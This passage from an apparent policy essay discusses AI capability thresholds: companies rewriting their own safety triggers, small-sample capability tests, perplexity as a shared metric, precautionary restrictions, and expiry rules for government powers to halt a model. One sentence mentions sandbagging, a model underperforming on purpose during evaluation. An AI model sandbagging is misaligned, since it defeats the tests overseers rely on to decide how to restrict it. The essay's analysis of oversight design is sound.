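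OpenAI has made much the same complaint about acting alone. *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The paper proposes shared capability thresholds that no company could pass without first proving its safeguards were adequate. That would answer Anthropic's objection if every serious developer took part. But InfoCom notes that the proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Those are the third and fourth parts of the design, and without them the thresholds would still depend on companies keeping their promises.

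### Thresholds that move

A company that can rewrite its own triggers can avoid them. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as its models were reaching the framework's thresholds. Most of the document dated from 2023, and the intrusion had exposed gaps, particularly in how the company secured its tests, so the new rules may well be stricter. But a company that wanted weaker rules would also say that its old ones were outdated and had gaps, and outsiders would have trouble telling which it was doing.

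Thresholds need to be adjustable, as the stock exchanges found with their 350-point threshold. A sensible rule would let a developer tighten a threshold at once but loosen it only with the consent of an outside body, and never for a model already under test. Regulators could face a similar limit. Some evasion would still be possible, because people can reinterpret a rule without changing its wording, as the argument over "specified" shows. Publishing the reasons for each decision would at least let courts and journalists examine them.

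### Measuring near the limit

Tests tend to fail where a trigger most depends on them. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, when OpenAI assessed it. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as good as the test can measure, but not how much better. The flaws may also have appeared in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 recent flaws. With only 20 flaws, a model that succeeded on 12 could plausibly have a true success rate of anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent on flaws of that kind, so the result could not reliably show whether it had reached a trigger set at 70 per cent.

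OpenAI's preferred measure for shared thresholds is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Unlike an exam, it does not run out of questions. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A model might also perform badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The *Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging among the subjects that need more research.

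A partial answer is to restrict a model when danger can't be ruled out, without waiting for proof. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the Critical level, three and a half weeks before it confirmed this. Anthropic had activated stronger protections on similar grounds for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The weaker the test, the more often such a rule will restrict a safe model, which is a reason to spend money on better tests. The rule also doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought to test for, a limit that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in safety policies generally.

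### Powers that decay, and powers that stay

A power that nobody uses can disappear before anyone needs it. The Biden administration proposed the reporting rule that would have required an occasional email from five companies. The rule lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it, before the government had much experience reading such reports. Staff also leave and forget what they know. Zhang and colleagues suggest regular exercises for companies and officials to rehearse past incidents and near misses. It also helps to keep as few powers as possible in reserve. An agency can read reports and test models every week, leaving only the power to stop a model unused.

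The opposite fear is that officials will use a power simply because they have it, an objection Winter and Bullock raise to their own plan. They reply that reports, tests and better salaries are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can oversee the agencies. This is fair for the measures they list, but less reassuring about a power to halt a model, since the politicians may be the ones abusing it.

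The rule for ending that power matters as much as the trigger. In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than forty years later, because American law lets a president extend one each year by giving notice. An order to halt an AI model could instead expire after thirty days unless a court or legislature extended it, and the developer could end it sooner by showing that it had fixed the fault. An agency with a weak case would then lose its order within a month, but the order would still delay a dangerous model by a month, and somebody outside the company would examine the model before it went any further.
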